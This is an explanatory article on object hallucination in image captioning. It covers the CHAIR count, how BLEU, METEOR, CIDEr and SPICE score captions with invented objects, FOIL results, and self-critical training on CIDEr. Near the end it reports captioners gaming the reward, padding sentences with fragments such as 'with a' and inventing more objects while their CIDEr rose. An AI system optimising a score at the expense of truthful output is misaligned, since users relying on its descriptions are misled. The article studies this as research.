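# How caption metrics and human ratings came to reward fluent captions that name things not in the image

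## What image captioning is and how invented objects are counted

Image captioning is the task of having a computer describe a photograph in a sentence, such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". Developers build programs that do this, called captioners, to tell people with impaired vision what a picture shows and to let users search a collection of images in ordinary words.

Captioners sometimes name things that are not in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. A sentence with an invented object usually reads as smoothly as a correct one. Researchers rank captioners by scores that mostly compare a sentence with other sentences, so an invented object may lower the score very little. To measure this effect, researchers first needed a way to count invented objects.

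### How a captioner works

A captioner has an image encoder, a neural network that turns the pixels into a list of numbers, and a text generator, which turns those numbers into a sentence one word at a time. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2014) describes an early version. Its generator starts from the encoder's numbers and a marker for the beginning of a sentence, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the generator is given the words so far at each position in a caption that a person wrote, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the person's next word more probable. After training, the generator has no human caption to follow, so it picks a likely word, takes that word as its next input, and repeats until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence. Later captioners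 have much larger networks and far more training data, but they work in the same basic way.

This kind of training rewards a correct guess at the next word, whether the guess comes from the picture or from the words before it. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioner that produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph with no fork in it. They used one network to predict the objects from the image alone, and it predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A second network, given only the preceding words, ranked "fork" first, then "spoon" and "bowl". This kind of expectation about which words go together, regardless of the image, is called a language prior.

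### The photographs and the people who described them

Most work on captioning uses one collection of photographs, Microsoft Common Objects in Context, or COCO. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was made. The collection's makers wanted pictures with several objects in their natural surroundings, so they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of object types from a list of 80, together with kinds of scene. Labels record which of the 80 types appear in each picture and where. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then wrote five captions per picture. These are called reference captions because they serve as the standard for machine captions.

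The workers had instructions to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and write at least eight words. So the references leave things out on purpose. If none of an image's five references mentions a clock, there may be no clock, or all five workers may have thought it wasn't worth mentioning.

COCO has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. Chen and colleagues kept the reference captions for the test images private, so that nobody could tune a captioner to them, and ran a server that scored submissions. Because this is awkward for everyday work, most researchers test on images whose captions are public. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that most of the literature divides the data as Karpathy did. This "Karpathy split" sets aside 5,000 of the public images for validation and 5,000 for testing.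 The common version uses the other 113,287 for training, as in *Fast Image Caption Generation with Position Alignment* (2019), though some papers give a training set of about 82,000. A result reported "on COCO" usually refers to those 5,000 test images.

A captioner can do well on COCO even if it can name few types of object. *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2019) tests for this with 15,100 photographs from Open Images, a collection with labels for 600 object types. Nearly 400 of those types appear rarely or never in COCO's captions. Participants may train on COCO's captions and Open Images' labels, but not on any other image captions written by people. Each photograph has ten reference captions and an eleventh used as a sample of human performance. The benchmark groups its images by how much their contents differ from COCO's. "In-domain" images show only familiar types of object,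 "out-of-domain" images show only unfamiliar ones, and "near-domain" images show both.

In its errors on nocaps, a captioner trained only on COCO replaced unfamiliar objects with familiar ones that look similar. It described a picture of a man in a red hat holding up a shotgun as "A man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat," and it called a dolphin's fin a bird. People make a milder form of this mistake. In a pilot study for nocaps, one worker described a red panda as a brown rodent, and Agrawal and colleagues decided to show the writers a list of the objects in each picture before they began.

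### Three ways to fail

In an imaginary photograph, a girl sits on a couch reading a book, with a dog beside her, a coffee table in front of her and a clock on the shelf behind her. A caption for this photograph can go wrong in at least three largely unrelated ways.

"Girl on couch a the reading dog book" fails on fluency because it is bad English, whatever the picture shows. "A girl reading a book on a couch with a cat in her lap" is fluent but fails on precision because part of it is false. "A couch in a living room" is fluent and true but fails on coverage because it omits the girl, the dog and the book.

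Object hallucination is one kind of precision error. Describing the girl's blue book as red would also be imprecise, but it would not invent an object. Coverage is a looser requirement than precision. A reader can forgive a caption for omitting the clock more easily than for adding a cat. As Rohrbach and colleagues observe, captions are summaries, and nobody expects one to list everything in the scene.

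Researchers usually score captioners with reference-based metrics, which compare a machine caption with the reference captions for the same image. The best known are BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE, none of which uses the image itself.

### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a separate count for invented objects, CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It works in three steps. A program first finds every word in the caption that names one of COCO's 80 object types. It then checks each of those objects against a list of what the image contains. Finally it computes two rates over all the captions under test:

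CHAIRi = number of hallucinated objects ÷ number of all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = number of captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ number of all captions

The "i" stands for instance and the "s" for sentence. Lower is better for both. Here are three invented captions for the photograph of the girl on the couch.

| Caption | Objects that CHAIR counts | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| "A girl reading a book on a couch." | person, book, couch | none (0 of 3) |
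| "A young girl on a sofa with a puppy and a laptop." | person, couch, dog, laptop | laptop (1 of 4) |
| "A woman with a cat and a cup of coffee on a couch." | person, cat, cup, couch | cat, cup (2 of 4) |

Two of the three captions contain an invented object, so CHAIRs is 2/3, or 67%. The captions mention eleven objects in total, three of them invented, so CHAIRi is 3/11, or 27%. Papers differ in how they compute CHAIRi. *THRONE* (2024), a later benchmark for hallucination in free-form descriptions, treats the usual figure as an average of CHAIRi over images. Averaging the three captions' own rates (0, 25% and 50%) would give 25%. The difference is small here, but it grows when some captions mention many more objects than others.

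The second caption uses the words "sofa" and "puppy", while the labels use "couch" and "dog". Without a list of synonyms, CHAIR would count both words as invented objects or miss them altogether. Rohrbach and colleagues use a list that maps ordinary words to the 80 types. For instance, "player" becomes "person", and in an example from *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all become "dog". The program first changes plurals to singulars, and it has a rule for compounds so that "hot dog" isn't counted as a dog. The mapping loses some detail. The third caption calls the girl a woman, and CHAIR doesn't count this as an error because both words map to "person".

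The program counts an object as present in the image if it appears in either COCO's labels or the reference captions, from which the program extracts objects in the same way as from the machine caption. Rohrbach and colleagues use the word "table" to show why both sources are needed. COCO labels only dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, and the synonym list maps all of these to "dining table". Suppose a captioner writes that the girl's dog is lying next to a table, which is in fact a coffee table. Under the labels alone, the table would count as invented, but it counts as present if one of the five human writers mentioned it.

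The references alone are also insufficient, because people leave out so much. Chen and colleagues model this with p, the probability that a writer mentions an object in the picture. If writers decide independently, the chance that none of k writers mentions it is (1 − p)^k. For an elephant, p is high, and at least one of five captions will almost certainly mention it. For the clock on the shelf, p might be 0.2, and all five captions would omit it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A generated caption that correctly mentioned the clock would then count as a hallucination unless the labels recorded it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of the two sources wrongly raised the hallucination rates measured on real captions.

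Even with both, CHAIR still produces some false alarms. If a caption names a coffee table that is in the image but that no human writer mentioned, CHAIR counts it as an invented dining table.

### What the count leaves out

CHAIR is still in use after eight years, although its weaknesses are now well known. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, reports CHAIR scores on 500 COCO images, using the original synonym list and the same union of labels and captions.

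CHAIR's most serious limitation is its closed list of 80 object types. An invented violin is not counted, because "violin" is not on the list. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, measured how much this matters using captions in which one object had been deliberately replaced with a wrong one. In one set, FOIL, the swaps stay within COCO's vocabulary, such as a car for a bus, and CHAIR identified a wrong object in 79% of the altered captions. On a similar set that Petryk and colleagues built from nocaps, which covers a much wider range of objects, CHAIR's success rate fell to 14%. Their own metric, which uses a language model to pick out the objects, managed 45% on the nocaps set but only 40% on FOIL. CHAIR therefore works well for objects on its list, and this evidence carries some weight because it comes from researchers promoting a rival metric.

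Researchers can extend the list of objects that CHAIR checks, but they need images that already have object labels and a new table matching words to object types. Dai and colleagues, for example, adapted CHAIR to nocaps by merging the 600 object types of Open Images into 139 broader ones.

CHAIR also matches words without regard to their context. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, collect the consequences. If a caption remarks that an empty park would be a fine place for people to spend an afternoon, "people" counts as a hallucination. So does a "cat" that the caption reads off the lettering on a shirt. The word "orange" caused them so much trouble, since captions mostly used it for the colour and CHAIR took it for the fruit, that they dropped it from their main analysis. (Putting it back did not change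 their conclusions.)

These false alarms raise the rate, and the closed list lowers it, so a CHAIRs of 10% is a poor estimate of how often a captioner invents something. CHAIRs is better for judging which of two captioners invents more, if both describe the same images in roughly the same style, because most measurement errors then affect both.

Length is the part of style that matters most. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) warns that CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length. Suppose one in twenty of the objects a captioner names is invented, independently each time. A caption that names three objects then has a 14% chance of containing an invented one, and a caption that names ten has a 40% chance, so CHAIRs rises with length while CHAIRi stays at 5%.

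The definition excludes most other failures of precision. CHAIR does not check attributes, so a caption can call the blue book red without penalty. It does not check numbers either. In Chen and colleagues' example, a caption puts one person on the left and one on the right of a picture that contains only one person, and CHAIR counts no error. Nor does it check relations between objects, so a caption can wrongly put the dog on the table and the girl under it.

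CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions either. "A quiet afternoon at home" names none of the 80 objects, so it gets a perfect score. *OVFact* (2025), which proposes a factuality measure for long captions, notes that a captioner can improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects. The usual remedy is to report a second number for coverage. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* treats 1 − CHAIRi as the precision of the objects in a caption and defines recall as the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. It then combines the two in a harmonic mean called F1. The photograph of the girl contains six objects that CHAIR can count: the girl, the couch, the dog, the book, the table (if a reference mentions it) and the clock. "A girl reading a book on a couch" names three of them and invents nothing, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. "A quiet afternoon at home" has a recall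 of zero.

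## Why a caption with an invented bench can outscore a correct one

Rohrbach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioner, Neural Baby Talk, described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although there is no bench. Another, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone," which is correct. CIDEr gives the caption with the bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54, and SPICE gives them 0.22 and 0.13. METEOR scores the correct caption slightly higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.23.

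CHAIR counts the bench as invented, so none of the human writers can have mentioned one. Under all three metrics, a word that no writer used lowers the score. The caption with the bench must therefore gain more from its other words than it loses from "bench". A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three people described the photograph of the girl on the couch as follows (all three references are invented):

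- "a girl reading a book on a couch"
- "a girl sits on a couch with a dog"
- "a young girl reading on a couch with her dog"

One captioner produces a cautious caption, "a girl reading a book". Another produces "a girl reading a book on a couch with a cat". Only the longer caption contains a hallucination, because the girl's pet is a dog.

### BLEU and METEOR

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It scores a machine translation by how closely it resembles human translations of the same sentence. Captioning researchers adopted the method, using human captions in place of the translations. The COCO server run by Chen and colleagues computes BLEU along with METEOR, CIDEr and ROUGE, a metric from text summarization.

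BLEU starts from a precision for each length of n-gram, from single words to runs of four:

pₙ = number of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference ÷ number of n-grams in the caption

An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without this limit, "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect word precision against the reference "The cat is on the mat". With it, the precision is 2/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

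BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the caption and r is the reference length closest to it. For a whole test set, the program first sums the matches and lengths over all captions.

Every n-gram in "a girl reading a book" occurs in the first reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the caption has five words and the shortest reference has eight, so its BLEU score equals the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 8/5), or 0.55. The caption with the cat has precisions of 9/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8. It gets no credit for "cat" or for its fourth "a", because no reference has more than three. It is longer than the closest reference, so it has no brevity penalty and scores 0.87.

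The invented cat lowers the score only a little, partly because it is the last word of the sentence and so keeps only one n-gram of each length from matching. A wrong word in the middle of a long sentence is part of four 4-grams and keeps all of them from matching. The bench in the real caption is also the last word.

Papineni and colleagues expected BLEU scores to match human judgement only when averaged over a test set, not on single sentences, because quirks of wording would affect every system alike and cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove the advantage of a captioner that habitually writes longer sentences with a plausible guess at the end, because that advantage recurs in image after image.

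Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU has no direct measure of recall, the share of a reference that the machine's sentence reproduces. METEOR pairs up the words of the two sentences, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. With P as the share of the caption's words that have a partner and R as the share of the reference's words that have one, the score is

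F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³)

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both the caption and the reference. A scrambled caption breaks into many chunks and can lose up to half its score. If there are several references, the program scores the caption against each one and keeps the highest score.

The 9 in the formula gives recall most of the weight. Banerjee and Lavie had evidence for this choice. On Chinese-to-English translation systems, word recall alone correlated with human ratings at 0.94 and word precision at 0.75. A translator has to convey everything in the source sentence, so a heavy penalty for omissions makes sense. In captioning, the same weighting means that unsupported additions lower the score only slightly. The caption with the cat reproduces the whole first reference, so its recall is 1. Three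 of its eleven words don't match anything in that reference, yet it still scores 0.96. The short caption has perfect precision and a recall of 5/8, and it scores 0.65.

METEOR nevertheless ranked the two real captions correctly, possibly because it uses only the best-matching reference. If one writer had described the photograph in nearly the same words as TopDown, TopDown's short caption would score well, whatever the other writers had said.

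### CIDEr and SPICE

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe an image. They called this "human-likeness" and distinguished it from how much people like a caption. Even the human judgements they tested CIDEr against did not involve the image. Workers read three sentences and chose which of two was more similar to the third. The instructions did not mention pictures, though some workers commented that they had imagined the scene.

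CIDEr reduces words to their stems and gives each n-gram a weight:

weight = (the n-gram's share of all n-grams in the sentence) × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

An n-gram such as "on a", which occurs in the references for a great many images, gets a weight near zero, and a rare one gets a high weight. Each sentence then becomes a list of weights, g, which CIDEr treats as a vector. The score for n-grams of length n is the average cosine between the caption c and each reference s:

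CIDErₙ = average over the references of [g(c) · g(s)] ÷ [|g(c)| × |g(s)|]

The numerator adds up products of weights for the n-grams that the two sentences share. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, each the square root of the sum of the vector's squared weights. CIDEr is the mean of these scores for n from 1 to 4.

The example needs some invented word frequencies. Suppose "girl", "reading", "book", "couch", "dog" and "cat" each occur in the references for one image in a hundred. With logarithms to base 10, each has a weight of 2. "Sits", "young" and "her" occur for one image in ten and have a weight of 1, and "a", "on" and "with" occur for every image and have a weight of 0. (The first factor in the weight cancels out in a cosine, so it can be left aside.)

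The short caption has three weighted words, so its vector has a length of √12, or 3.46. The first reference has those three words and "couch", so its vector has a length of 4. Their cosine is 12 ÷ (3.46 × 4) = 0.87. The short caption's cosines with the other two references are 0.32 and 0.54, and the average of all three is 0.58. The caption with the cat has five weighted words, so its vector has a length of √20, or 4.47. Its cosines with the three references are 0.89, 0.50 and 0.63, with an average of 0.67.

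The intermediate caption, "A girl reading a book on a couch", scores 0.75. Adding "on a couch" to the short caption raises the score by 0.18, and then adding "with a cat" lowers it by 0.08. All three writers mentioned the couch, and the gain from that word is larger than the loss from adding the cat.

The penalty is small because an unmatched word enters only the denominator. "Cat" lengthens the caption's vector from 4 to 4.47, which multiplies every cosine by 0.89. More common words have lower weights and reduce the score less. A word with a weight of 1 would multiply the cosines by 0.97, and a word with a weight of 3 by 0.80. An invented table lowers the score less than an invented accordion because human writers mention tables more often. This is unfortunate, since captioners mostly invent ordinary things that would suit the scene. In Rohrbach and colleagues' tests, every captioner except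 one invented dining tables more often than any other object.

Vedantam and colleagues foresaw that people might tune captioners to exploit the metric, and they published a modified version, CIDEr-D, for the COCO server. It does not reduce words to stems. It also limits the credit for repeated n-grams and penalizes a difference in length:

CIDEr-Dₙ = 10 × average over the references of e^(−(l(c) − l(s))² ÷ 2σ²) × [min(g(c), g(s)) · g(s)] ÷ [|g(c)| × |g(s)|]

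In this formula, l is the number of words in a sentence and σ is 6. The factor of 10 brings the scores into a range similar to other metrics and lets them exceed 1. These changes guard against repetition and padding, but they don't measure whether a caption is true. In the example they would help the false caption, because the length penalty multiplies the five-word caption's similarity to the ten-word reference by 0.71 and the eleven-word caption's by 0.99.

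Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, wanted to get away from n-grams. They point out that "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different pictures but share a run of five words. SPICE first parses each caption into a scene graph, a diagram of the objects that the caption names, their attributes and the relations between them. It then breaks the graph into tuples: (girl) is an object, (girl, young) an attribute and (girl, on, couch) a relation. It merges the graphs of all the references into one and compares the two sets of tuples:

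P = matching tuples ÷ tuples in the caption

R = matching tuples ÷ tuples in the references

SPICE = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Synonyms count as matches, but a tuple with one wrong element gets no partial credit.

The three invented references yield eight tuples when extracted by hand: girl, couch, book, dog, young girl, girl reading book, girl on couch and girl with dog. All three tuples in the short caption match, giving it a SPICE score of 0.55. The caption with the cat scores 0.67 because five of its seven tuples match. The cat adds two tuples that don't match, "cat" and "girl with cat", but the couch adds two that do, "couch" and "girl on couch".

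The table below gives the results of these calculations and adds a fourth caption that names the right pet. The CIDEr column uses single words only.

| Caption | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a girl reading a book" | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| "a girl reading a book on a couch" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| "a girl reading a book on a couch with a cat" (false) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
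| "a girl reading a book on a couch with a dog" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

All four metrics score the false caption higher than the short true one. Three of them also score the caption with the dog higher than the otherwise identical caption with the cat. METEOR scores those two equally because the reference that best matches them mentions no pet.

The false caption partly deserves its lead over the short one because it mentions the couch. But each metric combines coverage and precision in one number, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that part of the caption is false.

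### Tests on real captions

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested how scores change when a captioner is prevented from inventing objects. They modified TopDown so that it had almost no chance of selecting a word for a COCO object absent from the image. Both the original and the modified version, TD-Restrict, chose the most probable available word at each step, so their captions were identical until the original named an absent object and TD-Restrict had to continue differently. In both examples they print, the original had invented a cat. The scores here are multiplied by 100.

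| Captioner | Caption | SPICE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopDown | "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room." | 12.1 | 23.8 | 69.7 |
| TD-Restrict | "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it." | 23.5 | 25.4 | 52.5 |
| TopDown | "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee." | 8.0 | 13.1 | 37.0 |
| TD-Restrict | "A black and white animal laying on the ground." | 7.7 | 15.9 | 17.4 |

CIDEr falls in both cases when the caption no longer mentions a cat, by more than half in the second. The second photograph does contain a frisbee, which is in TopDown's caption after the wrong animal but missing from TD-Restrict's. METEOR rises in both cases, while SPICE nearly doubles in the first and falls slightly in the second.

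Two examples can show that removing a hallucination sometimes lowers the score, but not how often. The change in score may also come from the rest of the sentence, not just the invented word. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the words after a hallucinated object differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time.

Rohrbach and colleagues measured how strongly a caption's score correlates with the absence of invented objects, across many captions from each of three captioners. The correlations ranged from 0.17, for METEOR on TopDown's captions, to 0.32, for SPICE on those of FC, a simpler captioner. CIDEr's correlations lay between 0.19 and 0.26, and SPICE had the highest correlation for each captioner. Squaring these correlations shows that the presence or absence of an invented object accounts for roughly 3% to 10% of the variation in scores.

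These numbers make the metrics look somewhat worse than they are. Most captions contain no invented object, and a rare yes-or-no event cannot correlate very strongly with a score that varies for many other reasons. In Rohrbach and colleagues' main results, FC invented an object in 15.4% of its captions and TopDown in 8.4%. At such rates, the correlations imply that captions with an invented object score about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations lower on average than captions without one, though the two groups overlap heavily. Some of the gap may be due to the images, since a confusing photograph can lead a captioner both to invent an object and to choose words that no human writer used.

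The overlap makes a score a poor guide to the risk of hallucination. Among captions with SPICE scores between 10 and 20 out of 100, TopDown's contained invented objects less often than FC's, but a person couldn't tell the two groups apart from the score alone.

### The evidence from FOIL

The same metrics look considerably better on another test, FOIL, which pairs each original COCO caption with an altered version that names one wrong object. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) built FOIL to test whether neural networks that take in both images and text can detect such errors, and described it in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. Petryk and colleagues tested CHAIR on the same set.

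"FOIL it!" created false captions by replacing one word in a correct caption with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". It replaced a word only if more than one writer had used it for that image, so that the change would affect something prominent, and only with an object missing from the image's labels. When this gave several possible false captions, as it usually did, the paper kept the one to which an existing captioner, trained on COCO, assigned the highest probability. The false captions are therefore quite plausible, but people can still spot them. When three people judged whether a caption was correct, the majority was right 93% of the time.

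A metric succeeds on a pair if it scores the original caption higher than the altered one. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025), a survey of captioning metrics, reports that CIDEr succeeds on 85.7% of pairs, SPICE on 75.5%, METEOR on 70.1%, BLEU-4 (BLEU with n-grams up to four words) on 66.2%, and ROUGE on 54.6%. Random guessing would succeed on half. The best result in the survey, 97.3%, is from RefFLEUR, which gives both the photograph and the references to a large language model that accepts images.

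Most of these scores improve with more references. The clearest example is in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023), which proposes another metric. It gives the same 85.7% for CIDEr and 66.2% for BLEU-4 with one reference, and 94.1% and 87.0% with four. The exact percentages vary from paper to paper. *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022) reports 82.5% for CIDEr with one reference and 90.6% with four. Its figure for ROUGE with one reference is 71.7%, far above the survey's 54.6%. CIDEr does much better than chance in all of them.

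CIDEr compares well with some metrics that use the image. CLIPScore, which needs no references, measures the similarity between a caption and a photograph with CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with text. The version most papers use has a success rate of 87.2%. CIDEr does better with four references, as *Polos* (2024) also notes. Adding one reference to CLIPScore raises its success rate to 91.0%, so references can help reveal a false object even when the metric already uses the image.

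*Mutual Information Divergence* observes that the word the alteration removed is usually still in the references, which explains these results. A randomly chosen reference contains it about 67% of the time, and a set of four about 87%. If the altered caption has "cat" where the references have "dog", a metric can rank the pair correctly by matching words. BLEU computed on single words succeeds on 65.7% of pairs with one reference and 85.4% with four, very close to how often the references contain the word.

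CIDEr exceeds those proportions, but part of its lead may have little to do with the image. If the references contain neither "dog" nor "cat", BLEU on single words gives both captions the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. CIDEr rarely produces a tie, because the caption with the rarer word has a longer vector and therefore a lower score. If this favoured the right caption half the time, CIDEr would succeed on about 83% of pairs with one reference and 93% with four. The reported figures are 82.5% to 85.7% with one reference and 90.6% to 94.1% with four.

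The signal appears to weaken in longer texts. *Models See Hallucinations* (2023) reports results on a similar test with 1,900 pairs of paragraphs about videos. In each pair, at least one sentence of the false paragraph names something wrong. CIDEr succeeds on 77.9% of these pairs, METEOR on 72.9% and BLEU-4 on 66.1%. The videos and paragraphs also differ from COCO's images and captions in ways other than length, so length may not be the only reason for CIDEr's lower figure.

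### Why both findings hold

In a FOIL pair, the two captions are identical except for one word. They earn nearly the same credit for their shared words, so the difference between their scores comes almost entirely from the changed word. The metric ranks the pair correctly as long as the wrong word lowers the score, even slightly. In the invented example, the CIDEr scores of the dog and cat captions differ by 0.15, all of it due to that one word.

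Captions from two captioners usually differ by more than one word. Neural Baby Talk's caption for the woman on the phone has twelve words and TopDown's has eight, so the difference in their scores reflects every word that appears in only one of them. The invented bench still lowers the score, but other differences can easily outweigh it, as the couch did in the photograph of the girl.

FOIL also tests for a kind of mistake that lowers the score more than adding an object does. Changing "dog" to "cat" removes a word that matched the references and adds one that doesn't, so the caption loses credit and is also penalized. Adding a cat to a caption that named no pet incurs only the penalty. With the made-up word weights, the replacement lowers the CIDEr score by 0.15 and the addition by 0.08. Neural Baby Talk's bench was an addition. FOIL's design also guarantees that several writers mentioned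 the replaced object, whereas a captioner may add its invented object in a part of the scene that the writers passed over.

The size of the penalty does not affect a FOIL result. A metric that deducted a thousandth of a point for every false object would get a perfect score on the test. Researchers who compare captioners by their average scores need a metric with a larger penalty, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a small deduction for each invented object.

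Another set of caption pairs supports this account. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 human captions for each of 1,000 photographs and had workers judge which of two further captions was more like the human ones. *Mutual Information Divergence* finds that with five references, about as many as COCO provides, CIDEr agrees with the workers on 98.1% of pairs in which one caption belongs to a different photograph, but on only 64.8% of pairs that two early captioners wrote for the same photograph. BLEU-4 drops from 90.6% to 54.7%, slightly above chance. The workers were judging how similar the sentences were, which is what the metrics are supposed to measure, so differences in wording can mislead the metrics even when no one is judging whether a caption is true.

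## Training captioners to maximise CIDEr

From 2016 onwards, researchers used CIDEr to train captioners as well as to rank them. A weak penalty for naming objects that aren't in the image does more harm in training than in ranking, because it can change what a captioner writes rather than just put the wrong captioner first.

### How self-critical training works

The usual method is self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) designed, in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, to fix two faults in ordinary training. First, the generator learns by continuing human captions but later has to continue its own, so an early mistake can produce a sentence unlike those it was trained on, and the errors accumulate. Second, ordinary training rewards predicting the next word, while researchers judge the finished caption by CIDEr.

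They can't simply put CIDEr in place of the usual training target. Ordinary training needs to know how a tiny change to each number in the network would change the result, and CIDEr changes only in jumps, when one word replaces another. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only a score for a finished caption. For each training image, SCST goes through four steps:

1. The captioner writes a caption by sampling. It draws each word at random according to its own probabilities, so it picks a word with a probability of 20% one time in five.
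2. It writes a second caption for the same image greedily, taking the most probable word every time, as it would in use.
3. A program computes the CIDEr-D score of both captions from the image's reference captions.
4. The program subtracts the greedy caption's score from the sampled caption's. If the difference is positive, the training procedure makes the words of the sampled caption more probable. If it is negative, the procedure makes them less probable.

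The size of the adjustment at each position t comes from this gradient:

∂L/∂sₜ = (r(sampled) − r(greedy)) × (pₜ − 1ₜ)

L, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the expected score. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, s, and converts these into probabilities, p. The last term, 1ₜ, is 1 for the word the captioner sampled and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so after a good sample the raw score of the sampled word rises in proportion to 1 − p, and the raw score of every other word falls in proportion to its probability.

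Suppose the greedy caption for the girl on the couch is "a girl reading a book", with a CIDEr score of 0.58, and the sampled caption is "a girl reading a book on a couch with a cat", with 0.67. The sampled caption scores higher, and SCST gives every word in a caption the same credit, so "cat" becomes more probable along with "couch", although "couch" raised the score and "cat" lowered it. If the greedy caption had already mentioned the couch, it would have scored 0.75, and the same sample would have made "cat" less probable. The network can learn what each word contributes only by averaging over many samples.

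SCST uses the greedy caption's CIDEr score as a baseline, which it subtracts from the score of each sampled caption. CIDEr is never negative, so without a baseline, training would make every sampled caption more probable, and good ones would only gain faster than bad ones. Subtracting the baseline makes the adjustments less noisy without changing their average direction. Earlier methods trained an extra component to predict the score and used its prediction as the baseline, whereas SCST needs only one more caption per image.

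### Why researchers adopted it

An ensemble of four captioners trained with SCST raised the best CIDEr score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. (Scores in this section are multiplied by 100, except in the example of the girl.) On the Karpathy split, SCST raised the CIDEr score of a simple captioner without attention from 90.9 to 106.3. Its BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE scores rose too, although SCST optimised only CIDEr. Training on other metrics worked less well. When Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioner on METEOR, its METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but its CIDEr score fell to 80.5.

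*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) reports that it was common practice to follow ordinary training with SCST on CIDEr-D.

Captioners exploited the metric in the first version of SCST, which left the end-of-sentence marker out of the score. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, despite CIDEr-D's protections against padding. Rennie and colleagues solved this by counting the end marker as a word, which greatly reduced the reward for unfinished sentences. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) quotes a caption with a similar ending, "a little girl holding a cat in a of a", as a product of CIDEr training. Readers can see that such a caption is faulty from the text alone, but a false object at the end of a well-formed sentence is much harder to notice without the photograph.

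Rennie and colleagues looked at photographs and thought SCST made their attention captioners, which can concentrate on different parts of the image for different words, more accurate. One of their examples shows a boat in an unusual place. The attention captioners' first choice was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" after ordinary training and "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" after SCST. The captioners without attention went from "a couple of bikes parked next to each other" to "a statue of a man on a bike with a building". These are a few chosen examples. Rennie and colleagues did not count invented objects, and CHAIR did not yet exist.

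### Hallucination before and after

Two years later, Rohrbach and colleagues made the count on the 5,000 test images of the Karpathy split, comparing captioners after ordinary training with the same designs after SCST.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
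| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |

CIDEr training changed TopDown the most, raising the number of its captions that contained an invented object from about 420 to about 680 out of 5,000. Its CIDEr score also rose by nearly ten points, so it would have looked like a clear improvement on a leaderboard. Invented objects also became more common in the captions from TopDown-BB, which applies attention to regions picked out by an object detector, and Att2In, an older attention captioner.

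FC and LRCN, which have no attention, don't fit this pattern. FC gained more CIDEr points than TopDown-BB or Att2In, yet it hallucinated less than before by both measures. LRCN gained two points and hallucinated objects in the same share of captions as before. A higher CIDEr score after SCST therefore doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination.

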